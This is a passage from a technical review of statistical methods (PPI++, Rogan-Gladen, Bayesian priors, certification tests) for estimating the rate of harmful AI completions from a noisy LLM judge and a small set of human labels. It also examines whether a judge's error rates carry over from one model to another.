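| Labelled: harmless, not flagged | (1 − rate) × specificity | 361 |
| Judge only: flagged | apparent rate, from the misclassification equation | 175 |
| Judge only: not flagged | 1 − apparent rate | 1,825 |

The likelihood is the probability of these counts for given values of the three unknowns. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

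**log-likelihood = sum over the six rows of count × log(probability)**

The maximum likelihood estimates are the three values that make this sum as large as possible. In this example, they are a rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, because these values make every predicted probability equal to the observed share.

Real data rarely fit this exactly. Suppose the judge had flagged 235 of the 2,000 judge-only completions, or 11.75%, while the labelled subset stayed the same. The extra flags could come from more harmful completions or from more false alarms, so the model adjusts both estimates, by amounts that depend on how precisely the labels determine each. The estimated rate rises to about 6.1%, and the estimated specificity falls to about 0.94.

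PPI++ would also give about 6.1%, since the two methods are equivalent in large samples. Two yes-or-no labels have four possible combinations, whose probabilities sum to one, so only three of those probabilities are free to vary. The model also has three unknowns and can therefore fit any pattern of labels, which means any gain in precision over PPI++ has to come from outside knowledge. In the simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, maximum likelihood gave slightly wider intervals than PPI++ and coverage closer to the intended level, but no real gain in precision.

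### What knowledge of the judge is worth

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, work out the best case, in which the evaluator knows both error rates exactly:

**variance = variance from the human labels alone / (1 + ρ² × n/m)**

As before, ρ² is the squared correlation between the human and judge labels, n is the number of judge-only completions and m is the number of labelled ones. In the running example, this lowers the standard error to 0.67 points, from 0.93 with PPI++. The advantage grows with the number of judge labels, because PPI++ still has to estimate from 400 human labels how the judge's flags relate to harm. With 20,000 judge-only completions, the standard error would be 0.26 points, compared with 0.89 for PPI++.

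In practice, prior knowledge is less exact. The table shows the effect that several kinds of correct prior knowledge would have in the running example. "Within 1 point" means a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Outside knowledge of the judge | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| Specificity within 5 points | 0.92 |
| Specificity within 1 point | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity exactly | 0.91 |
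| Specificity exactly | 0.75 |
| Both exactly | 0.67 |

The 380 harmless completions in the labelled subset already give the specificity to within 1.1 points, so prior knowledge less precise than that adds almost nothing. Few evaluators can claim more precise knowledge, since specificities ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 in the audits described earlier, and one judge's specificity differed by 12 points within a single experiment.

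Wrong knowledge biases the estimate, and more data don't remove the bias. Shen and colleagues show that for small mistakes the bias is proportional to

**rate × error in sensitivity − (1 − rate) × error in specificity**

with the sign reversed, so mistakes about specificity matter most when the behavior is rare, as they do in the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the evaluator in the running example fixed the specificity at 0.96 instead of the true 0.95, the estimate would settle at about 5.8%. Overstating the sensitivity by ten points would lower it by only about 0.4 points. By their formulas, fixing both error rates beats estimating them only if the assumed specificity is within about 0.8 points of the truth, even when the assumed sensitivity is exactly right.

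### Bounds taken from the labels

Shen and colleagues therefore use a constrained estimator, which maximizes the same likelihood but lets the sensitivity and the false alarm rate vary within set intervals instead of fixing them. They derive these intervals from the labelled subset, though the intervals could also come from external information. For each error rate, they start from a uniform prior, update it with the labelled counts, and take the interval that contains the true value with 75% probability.

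In the running example, the sensitivity must lie between about 0.67 and 0.87 and the specificity between about 0.93 and 0.96. The unconstrained estimates, 0.80 and 0.95, fall within these bounds, so the constrained estimate of the behavior rate is the same 5%. The bounds change the estimate only when the share of completions the judge flags differs by at least about two percentage points between the judge-only and labelled sets. The estimator then attributes less of the difference to the judge's errors and more to the behavior rate.

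The best-case formula does not apply to these bounds because they contain no outside knowledge. They regularize the fit, adding a little bias to reduce variance. A 75% interval misses the true value a quarter of the time, and two independent 75% intervals are both correct only 56% of the time.

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets with human labels. On Jigsaw Toxic Comment and Hate Speech Offensive, they estimated how often a small language model misclassified a comment. On SafeRLHF, a collection of model responses with safety labels, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave an unsafe response. The constrained estimator's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and the other methods that treat all completions as one group, roughly the reduction that 10% more human labels would give. In simulations it also beat the Rogan-Gladen estimator, especially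 when labels were scarce.

A second version sorts completions into three groups by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates in each. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF with few labels. The comparison included a version of PPI++ that uses the same groups, so the confidence scores alone don't explain the gain. Some of the gain depends on assigning more labels to the groups where the judge seems uncertain. When the researchers divided the labels in proportion to group size, the method still performed clearly better on SafeRLHF, but the differences on Jigsaw were smaller.

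The paper measures these gains by bias, variance and mean squared error, but does not test whether a confidence interval around the constrained estimate would contain the true rate as often as it should. Its theory covers only fixed error rates, and it acknowledges that using the same labels for the bounds and the fit falls outside that theory.

The method can also do very badly when the behavior is rare. One simulation used 10,000 labels from a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, plus 100 human labels. At a true rate of 50%, the constrained estimate had a typical error of 1.3 points, compared with 5 points for the human labels alone. At a true rate of 1%, its typical error was 7.7 points, while the human labels alone would have been off by about 1 point. The average estimate was 1.8%, so a few very inaccurate estimates probably account for most of the error.

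Shen and colleagues warn that very few examples of one kind can leave the model poorly determined. When 1% of completions are harmful, more than a third of samples of 100 contain none. The procedure then has only its uniform prior for the judge's sensitivity and limits the sensitivity to between 0.125 and 0.875, which excludes the true value of 0.99.

### Priors and the Santa Clara antibody survey

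A bound rules out values outside it but treats those inside as equally acceptable, whereas a Bayesian prior gives each value a weight. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each combination of behavior rate, sensitivity and specificity is after seeing the data. The spread of behavior rates in the posterior gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity and can't include negative rates.

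A convenient prior for an error rate works like extra labels. Suppose an earlier audit of the judge found 38 false alarms among 760 harmless completions. Adding those counts to the 19 in 380 from the labelled subset triples the number of labels for estimating specificity and lowers the standard error in the running example from 0.93 to 0.84 percentage points. This assumes that the judge had the same specificity in the audit and the labelled subset.

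A dispute early in the coronavirus pandemic shows how much such assumptions can matter. In April 2020 a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for demographic differences between the sample and the county, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which meant 50 to 85 times as many infections as reported cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

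The result depended on the test's specificity. In validation studies, 399 of 401 samples from uninfected people had tested negative, a specificity of 0.995. If the true specificity were 0.985, 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 50 positives, the number the team found. The validation data don't rule that out, because a test with a specificity of 0.985 would give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time.

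*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) fitted the survey and validation data together, with uniform priors on the infection rate, specificity and sensitivity. The 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 1.8%, so the survey gave no strong evidence that infection was common. *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bennett and Steyvers, 2020) also used a joint Bayesian model and estimated lower rates than the Stanford team did.

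The team's revised report used 13 studies of specificity and 3 of sensitivity. Pooling them would have been valid only if the test performed identically in every study, and the results varied too much for that. Gelman and Carpenter instead used a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution. The data help determine how wide that distribution is, and its width determines how strongly the other studies inform the estimate of the test's performance in Santa Clara. An evaluator could model earlier audits of a judge in the same way.

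With a weak prior on the spread, the interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%, although only 1.5% of the sample had tested positive. Three studies were too few to show how much sensitivity varies, so the model allowed for the possibility that the test had missed nearly all infections in Santa Clara. Gelman and Carpenter then chose a stronger prior, under which a typical new study would have a sensitivity between 0.78 and 0.87. The interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%, while the middle estimate stayed at 1.6%.

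The blog post *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (May 2020) gives an interval of 0.3% to 2.4% for the infection rate, compared with 0.7% to 1.8% in the study. It attributes most of the extra width to the possibility that the test's error rates differ between laboratories.

### Testing a rate against a limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs assurance that the behavior rate is below some limit L, for example before releasing a model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The test starts by assuming the rate is at least L, and certifies the model only if the judge flags too few completions for that to be plausible.

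The misclassification equation first converts the limit into the apparent rate that this judge would report for a model exactly at the limit. For a limit of 8% in the running example, the converted limit is 5% + 0.75 × 8%, or 11%. The apparent rate has to fall below this by a margin that covers the uncertainty in the flags and in both error rates. Write L′ for the converted limit, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled completions with and without the behavior. For a 5% risk of certifying a model at the limit, the threshold is

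**threshold = L′ − 1.645 × √[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ]**

This gives a threshold of 8.6%. The judge flagged 8.75% of the completions, so the model fails certification even though its true rate is 5%. It would have passed on the 400 human labels alone, because the threshold for those is 5.8% and people marked 5% of the completions as harmful.

That loss of power is typical for this judge. By the paper's formulas, a model with a true rate of 5% would pass the judge-based test a little under half the time, but would pass a test using only the human labels about three quarters of the time. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the model would pass the judge-based test about 96% of the time. Feng and colleagues call the shortfall caused by estimating the error rates the "Oracle Gap".

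They also derive the condition under which the judge-based test beats the human labels when judge labels are unlimited:

**J² > [ L² × Se(1 − Se)/rate + (1 − L)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − rate) ] / [ rate × (1 − rate) ]**

In the running example, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 1.32. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the judge would need a specificity of about 0.99 to satisfy the condition.

Like the Rogan-Gladen interval, the test ignores what the human labels show directly about the model. In experiments on the three datasets that Shen and colleagues used, PPI-based tests usually had more power. Feng and colleagues accept this loss of power because their method shows how good the judge is and which judge to choose. That seems a weak reason to use the less powerful test, since an evaluator can publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity and still make the decision with PPI++.

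The theorem limits the risk of false certification to the chosen 5% plus a term of unspecified size that shrinks as one over the square root of each sample size. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee the paper describes. With 20 labelled harmful completions, one over the square root of the sample size is 0.22, so the theorem alone can't show that the risk is close to 5%, though it stayed near 5% in the experiments. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures or extremely small labelled subsets.

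To narrow the gap, they suggest restricting the estimated error rates to ranges known in advance, such as a sensitivity above 0.8 or a false alarm rate below 0.2 for a judge like GPT-4. An evaluator might realistically know such bounds, but the limit on false alarms would have no effect here, because the labels already put the judge's false alarm rate near 0.05.

### Assumptions the labels cannot check

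The main objection to adding outside knowledge is that the data often can't show when that knowledge is wrong. Suppose the evaluator in the running example uses an earlier audit to require that the judge's specificity be at least 0.96. The fitted specificity is then exactly 0.96, and the estimated behavior rate rises from 5% to about 5.7%. At that specificity, the labelled subset should contain about 15 false alarms. It contains 19, which could easily happen by chance. A standard test on all the data would not reject the assumption either.

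With enough additional labels, researchers could detect that the assumption is wrong, but they would then no longer need it. Outside knowledge helps only when it is more precise than the estimates from the labels, and in that case the labels are too imprecise to check it well.

The reply is that without such assumptions an interval can be too wide to use, as with the Santa Clara survey, where it extended to an infection rate of 16%. Gelman and Carpenter add that an analysis without priors still makes an assumption about how much the error rates vary. The Stanford team had pooled its validation studies, which amounts to being certain that the test's error rates never vary. A prior at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can change it and see how the estimate changes. When Gelman and Carpenter refitted the model with a range of priors, the upper end of the interval depended heavily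 on how much they allowed sensitivity to vary, while the lower end was fairly stable.

This reply is less persuasive for an AI evaluation with a random labelled subset. Nobody knew which of the 3,330 people in Santa Clara had been infected, so every estimate had to depend on the test's error rates. An AI evaluator can have people label some of the model's own completions, and in the running example PPI++ then gives an interval of 3.2% to 6.8% without any assumption about the judge. Priors are more useful when the labelled subset is tiny, or when the labelled completions come from another model and so provide no direct evidence about this one.

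In that last case, an evaluator who trusts only rough bounds can report the range of behavior rates they allow. If the sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90 and the specificity between 0.94 and 0.96, an apparent rate of 8.75% is consistent with any true rate from 3.3% to 7.2%. Sampling error would widen that range. More judge labels would reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty that comes from the bounds.

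## Whether a judge's error rates carry over from one model to another

An evaluator who has paid for 400 human labels on one model would like to reuse them for the next, since a leaderboard may compare dozens of models and labeling each from scratch costs far more than labeling once. Lee and colleagues favor such reuse, while Fiedler warns against it. They agree about the algebra but disagree about whether judges make mistakes at the same rates on different models, which is an empirical question.

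### What has to stay the same

Lee and colleagues list what each correction method carries over from the labelled model to a new one. The table applies their list to two new models in the running example, where the labelled model complies with harmful requests 5% of the time. One new model complies 9% of the time, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The other complies 5% of the time, like the labelled model, but the judge's specificity on it is 0.93 instead of 0.95.

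| Method, using the first model's labels | What must be equal for both models | Estimate when the true rate is 9% | Estimate when the true rate is 5% and specificity is 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw apparent rate | (uses no labels) | 11.75% | 10.65% |
| Human labels alone | Behavior rate | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| PPI | Judge's average error | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Harmful shares of flagged and unflagged completions | Those two shares | 6.3% | 5.8% |
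| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 9.0% | 7.5% |

Only Rogan-Gladen gets the 9% model right, because the judge's average error and its precision both change with the behavior rate.

Lee and colleagues think the behavior rate normally changes. Evaluators usually collect the labelled subset in advance, often to study the judge's mistakes, and keep it fixed while new completions arrive in batches with different rates. The judge and its instructions stay the same, so it seems reasonable to treat its error rates as fixed.

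The simulation used the same 0.9 and 0.7 judge as before. The true rate was 50% in the 1,000 unlabelled responses and varied from 25% to 75% in the 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 repetitions, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. With this judge, PPI would be about 10 points too low when the labelled rate was 25% and 10 points too high when it was 75%.

The simulated judge had identical error rates in both sets, so the simulation shows what follows from assuming that error rates carry over, but gives no evidence that they do. The Chatbot Arena test gives no evidence of this either, because it apparently measured the error rates separately for each model. In the last column of the table, where the judge's specificity changes but the behavior rate stays the same, Rogan-Gladen does worse than every other correction.

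### Sharing labels turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen

PPI++ was the more precise method when the labels came from the model under study, so it's natural to ask whether it could also use another model's labels. Fiedler proves that it can, but that it then becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator. With shared labels, PPI++ has the form

**estimate = human rate on the old model + λ × (apparent rate of the new model − apparent rate of the old model)**

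With a model's own labels, any fixed weight λ gives an unbiased estimate. With two models, the apparent rates differ by J times the true difference, so only a weight of 1/J recovers the true difference. In the running example, the weight has to rise from 0.37 to 1.33, and the estimate for the 9% model is then 5% + 1.33 × 3 points, or 9%. The old weight would give 6.1%.

With shared labels, a worse judge gets more weight because 1/J grows without limit as J falls toward zero. Any estimator that shares labels this way has to undo the same shrinkage.

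Sharing is most attractive for comparisons. If both corrections use the same error rates, the specificity cancels and leaves

**estimated difference = difference in apparent rates / J**

For the 5% and 9% models, the estimated difference is 3 points divided by 0.75, or 4 points. If the completions are independent, its standard error is about 1.4 points with 400 labels shared between the models. Correcting each model separately, with 400 labels for each, gives a standard error of 2.6 points with Rogan-Gladen and 1.5 with PPI++. Sharing labels therefore gives a slightly smaller standard error than PPI++ with half as many labels, provided that the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

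If the raw judge ranks two models in the wrong order, the shared correction keeps that order and enlarges the gap.

### How a small mismatch becomes a large error

The second new model in the table shows that a small change in the judge's specificity can distort the corrected estimate. Of this model's completions, 5% are harmful, and the judge flags 80% of those. It also flags 7% of the harmless ones, so the apparent rate is 4% + 6.65%, or 10.65%. Using the old specificity of 0.95, the evaluator subtracts 5 points and divides by 0.75, which gives about 7.5%, so two equally safe models appear to differ by about 2.5 points.

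More completions make this worse. With 2,000 completions from each model, the 95% interval for the difference would be centered on 2.5 points and just reach zero. With 20,000, it would run from about 1.6 to 3.5 points, so the evaluator would report a difference that doesn't exist.

Fiedler gives the general formula for the error, where each change is the new model's value minus the old one's:

**error = [ rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − rate) × change in specificity ] / J**

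A two-point drop in specificity produces an error of 2.5 points when the judge's J on the labelled model is 0.75, and 7.6 points when it is 0.25. Sensitivity again matters much less at a 5% rate. A 20-point drop in sensitivity, from 0.80 to 0.60, would have put the estimate off by only 1.3 points.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the same formula and explain how it can apply to a judge that has no information about which model it is grading. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.98 on plain refusals and 0.88 on refusals followed by a safe discussion of the topic. If plain refusals make up 70% of the first model's harmless completions and 50% of the second's, the judge's overall specificity is 0.95 on the first model and 0.93 on the second, even though its specificity on each kind of completion is the same for both. Lee and colleagues'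 argument that the judge and its instructions haven't changed is therefore not enough, because the mix of completions may differ between models.

Fiedler also simulated comparisons in which one model was truly 5 points better than the other. In one set of simulations, the judge's J differed between the models by 0.05 while its overall level varied. Intervals from the shared Rogan-Gladen correction contained the true difference too rarely at moderate values of J, and even more rarely at low ones. In the other set, J was 0.3 for the first model and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the second. When this gap was largest, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected judge. PPI++ with separate labels kept coverage close to 95% in the first set and remained fairly stable in the second as the gap in J grew. Sensitivity and specificity were equal in these simulations and rose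 together, so their effects partly cancelled, which may not happen with real judges.

### Two models on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler's real-data test compares the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The measured behavior is a correct answer, so a flag means the judge accepted the response. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it implied the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key served as the human label.

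A random third of the questions provided the labels, and the other two thirds were used for testing. Shared Rogan-Gladen used only labels for Qwen's answers, to simulate adding Gemma 3 as a new model after Qwen had been labeled. One version of PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split evenly between the two models. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

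| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Math, Mistral Large | Math, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
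| PPI++, same number of labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

In biology, the judges' uncorrected scores already ranked the wrong model higher, and sharing labels between models roughly doubled or tripled the gap. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Correcting Gemma 3's score with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers put its accuracy at 24%, when it was 77%. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident error, but the intervals were still very wide because J was near zero.

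PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but overshot, and three of its four biology intervals excluded the true value. An unlucky split of the questions seems to explain this better than Fiedler's interpretation, which is that no method is safe with judges this poor. The published error rates imply that, in the labelled third, Gemma 3 answered 193 of 239 questions correctly and Qwen 163, a difference of 12.6 points. The human labels alone would therefore have overshot too, and weak judges could do little to correct the estimate. Both judges shared this split, so the second judge's result doesn't independently confirm the first's. Repeating the random split many times would show whether PPI++ has a coverage problem here.

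Math is the more worrying case because the usual warning signs were absent. J was moderate for both models, between 0.40 and 0.67, and did not clearly differ between them with either judge. The models were practically tied, but the shared Rogan-Gladen estimates put Qwen ahead with both judges, and both intervals excluded zero. With Gemma 4 as the judge, J differed by only 0.03, but the bias formula predicts an error of about 5 points for Gemma 3, which matches the observed error.

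Fiedler ran the same comparison on law and engineering questions. Across the four subjects and two judges, the shared Rogan-Gladen interval contained the true difference in two of eight cases. The PPI++ interval contained it in seven with the same number of labels, so the number of labels doesn't explain why sharing did worse. The eight cases aren't independent tests.

These results are about judging whether answers are correct, not about detecting refusals or harmful compliance. The task was also unusual because the final answer was hidden from the judges, whereas a judge of refusals sees the whole response. The two judges had exactly the same sensitivity on Gemma 3's biology answers, which suggests that the cause lay in the responses. Perhaps the explanations were too thin to imply an answer without the letter. The case shows that error rates can differ enough between two models to ruin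 a comparison, but it doesn't show how often that happens with safety judges.

### Checking the difference in J

Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference between models with an interval. The evaluator shouldn't share labels between them if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero.

In six of Fiedler's eight cases, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but in four of those six the shared Rogan-Gladen interval missed the true difference. With engineering questions and Mistral Large, for example, the shared correction gave a gap of 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2.

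One reason the difference in J misses failures is that J adds the two error rates together, so changes in them can cancel. Suppose the judge in the running example has a specificity of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 0.82 on the new model. J is still 0.75, but correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 7.7% when the true rate is 5%. Evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately and weight each difference as the bias formula does. In Fiedler's data, this would have flagged two of the four failures that the difference in J missed.

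The other reason is a shortage of labels. With 400 labels per model at a 5% behavior rate, each model's sensitivity is estimated from only about 20 completions that show the behavior. The difference in J then has a standard error of about 13 points, so its confidence interval will nearly always include zero. Specificity is easier to measure, but reliably telling 0.93 from 0.95 would still take about 2,200 labeled harmless completions from each model. With that many random labels, an evaluator could estimate each behavior rate directly, with a standard error of about half a point, and would hardly need the judge.

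*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reports the same problem when comparing prompts instead of models. Its automatic scorer, which looked for unsupported claims, wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable responses depending on the prompt condition, as judged by a reference model's labels. The audit contained only 164 acceptable responses, too few for a statistical test to rule out that all six rates were equal. The paper estimates that detecting a 10-percentage-point difference would take about 292 acceptable responses per condition.

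*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a more direct check. The evaluator estimates how the judge's scores relate to the reference labels on one model, uses that relationship to predict the average label for a new model, and compares the prediction with a small set of fresh labels. If the average error is not clearly different from zero, the evaluator reuses the old relationship. Otherwise, the evaluator either re-estimates it or publishes no rate. In the paper's test on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. Three variants of the original system passed, and one built to be unhelpful failed with an average error of −0.31.

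Testing the average error makes sense, since that is what biases the estimate. An error of 0.31 is easy to detect, but smaller errors can be missed. For a behavior with a 5% rate, 100 fresh labels measure the average error to within about two points, so a bias of two or three points would usually go undetected.

### Separate error rates for different kinds of completion

If a judge's error rates differ between models because the models write differently, an evaluator could measure the error rates separately for each style. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their method. The evaluator sorts completions by length or topic, for example, corrects the rate within each group using that group's error rates, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the new model's completions. The judge's error rates then have to be stable across models only within each group,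 which is a more plausible assumption. Shen and colleagues similarly group completions by the judge's confidence.

Some evidence suggests that the right grouping can matter a great deal. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of AI agents' recorded attempts at web tasks that experts labeled for success. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest attempts but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Estimates corrected with error rates borrowed from the other agents ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun that analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself causes the judges' mistakes, since long attempts may be harder to grade for other reasons.

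Sorting completions into narrow groups requires many labels. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided attempts into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, the groups containing at least five successes and five failures covered only 21% of the new agent's attempts, and the estimated success rate was off by an average of 19 percentage points. With 4,800 labels, the average error was still almost 8 points. Using two or three groups is more realistic, but the evaluator then has to know in advance which feature of a completion causes the judge's errors.

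When a new model produces a kind of completion that the labelled subset lacks, the evaluator can report a range for the rate. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, 20% of an agent's attempts belong to a group with no usable labels, and successes in the other groups make up 44.5% of all attempts. The success rate must then be between 44.5%, if every attempt in that group failed, and 64.5%, if every one succeeded. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the old error rates to the new group gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is below the lowest possible value.

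### Fresh labels for each model

The safest remedy is to label a random sample of each new model's completions and use PPI++, which needs no assumption about how the judge behaves on other models. In a partly synthetic test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues compared this approach with a shared correction, which applies the same judge error rates to every agent. The shared correction used the exact error rates for the original mix of attempts, so it had no sampling error from the labels. It was still wrong by up to 24.5 points, its 95% intervals contained the truth 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Estimates based on a random sample of human labels from each agent had biases below 0.3 points, and their intervals contained the truth about 94% to 95% of the time.

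Collecting fresh labels may also take less work than expected. In the running example, applying PPI++ to 100 new labels gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for a model with a 5% rate. Reusing the 400 old labels with Rogan-Gladen gives about the same standard error, even if the judge's error rates carry over perfectly. If specificity has fallen to 0.93, the typical error from reuse rises to about 3.2 points, while the typical error with fresh labels stays near 1.9. A sample of 100 contains only about five harmful completions, so its interval needs the small-sample care described earlier. Reuse still has an advantage in comparisons between models, where the shared error in specificity cancels, and in evaluations of so many models that even 100 labels each is too many to collect.

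Some safety evaluations already collect labels for particular models. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had people label 600 attempts to get around models' safeguards, sampled to cover different kinds of cases. Attempts rarely succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the team instead drew 100 attempts at random for each of them. PPI++ requires a random sample, but 100 attempts per model are too few to show whether the judge's specificity on those two models differs by a few points from its specificity on the others.

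### What would settle the question for safety judges

Existing audits suggest that safety judges do better on some models than on others, but most don't report the figures needed to confirm this. *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several conversation turns, compared two judges with human reviewers on five models and found especially low agreement for one of the judges on DeepSeek and Qwen3. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a hate speech judge disagreed with the human labels on 13.6% of texts overall, and the rate varied by source model.

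Disagreement between the judge and people can vary in this way even when the judge's error rates don't. The judge in the running example disagrees with people on 6% of completions when the behavior rate is 5%, and on 12.5% when it is 50%. Researchers need the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model, measured on random samples that include completions the judge passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't provide these figures, because people labeled only the completions that were flagged.

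A decisive study would give many models the same prompts, so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for differences between models. People would then label a random sample of each model's completions without knowing which model wrote them. The study would aim to measure how much the judge's error rates vary across models in general, which takes far fewer labels than proving that any particular pair differs.

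With 20 models, 400 labels each and a 5% behavior rate, for example, chance alone would give the measured specificities a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the true specificities had a standard deviation of 2 points, that figure would rise to about 2.3, and 20 models would be enough to detect the difference. Measuring sensitivity would require additional prompts or attacks that produce more harmful completions. The researchers could then leave out each model in turn, correct its rate using error rates from the other 19, and compare the result with its human labels.

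Whether error rates carry over probably depends on the judge and the behavior. At a J of 0.75, a 2-point spread in specificity across models adds a typical error of 2.5 points to a reused correction, which is too much for a behavior with a 5% rate. A spread of 0.3 points would add only 0.4 points, and an evaluator could reuse the labels and widen the interval to allow for this error.

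## How many human labels a judge saves, and what happens when the behavior is rare

If every new model needs its own human labels, an evaluator could estimate the rate from those labels alone, without the judge. In the running example, 400 random human labels give a rate of 5% with a standard error of 1.09 points. That estimate requires no judge prompt, no audit and no assumptions about error rates other than the labelers'. Adding 2,000 judge labels with PPI++ lowers the standard error modestly, to 0.93 points.

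One way to measure the return is to ask how many random human labels would give the same precision without a judge. The variance formula for PPI++ gives the answer as a multiple of the labels the evaluator already has:

**label-saving factor = 1 / [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)]**

As before, ρ² is the squared correlation between human and judge labels, n is the number of judge-only completions, and m is the number of human-labelled ones. In the running example, ρ² is 0.33 and the factor is 1.39, so 400 human labels combined with the judge's give the same precision as about 555 human labels alone. Even unlimited judge labels would only raise that to about 600.

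About 280 human labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 400 human labels alone, so the judge saves about 120 labels. Reading those would take four hours at two minutes each, and writing and checking a good judge prompt can easily take longer.

### A ceiling of two

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, at any sample size, no unbiased estimator built from the same yes-or-no labels has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best weight. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, and assumes that people label a random sample and that the estimator ignores the text of the prompts. Under these conditions, the label-saving factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − ρ²).

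Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a good score. Under these conditions, the judge can at most double the value of each human label, however many completions it grades.

The paper presents this as a result about evaluation at the frontier, where a new model may be better at a task than the judge grading it. In a safety evaluation, though, the "score" is the share of harmless completions, which is 95% in the running example, and the judge agrees with people on 94.25%. The ceiling therefore applies because the judge misclassifies more completions (5.75%) than are harmful (5%), regardless of which model is more capable.

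A short argument shows why that matters. The judge's mistakes are its false alarms plus its misses, and the harmful completions are the ones it caught plus its misses. If the mistakes are at least as numerous as the harmful completions, the false alarms must be at least as numerous as the catches, so precision is at most 50%. The squared correlation can also be written as

**ρ² = J × (precision − share of unflagged completions that show the behavior)**

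J is at most 1 and the part in parentheses is at most one half, so ρ² can't exceed one half for any judge better than chance. In the example, ρ² is 0.75 × (0.457 − 0.011), or 0.33.

The same formula gives a quick upper limit on how much a judge can help, because ρ² can never be larger than the judge's precision. The screening judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had a precision of 22%, so on those attacks it could have increased the effective size of a random set of human labels by at most 28%.

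Overall agreement can't replace this check. In the running example, a judge that flagged 5% of completions at random would agree with people 90.5% of the time, and its number of flags would be right on average, but it would save no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that such useless judges exist at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

In their experiments, the savings mostly stayed under the ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they replaced the answer key with the judge model's own answers. The factor exceeded two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers and GPT-4 served as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. They also report that the gain rarely exceeded 50% in earlier studies of PPI.

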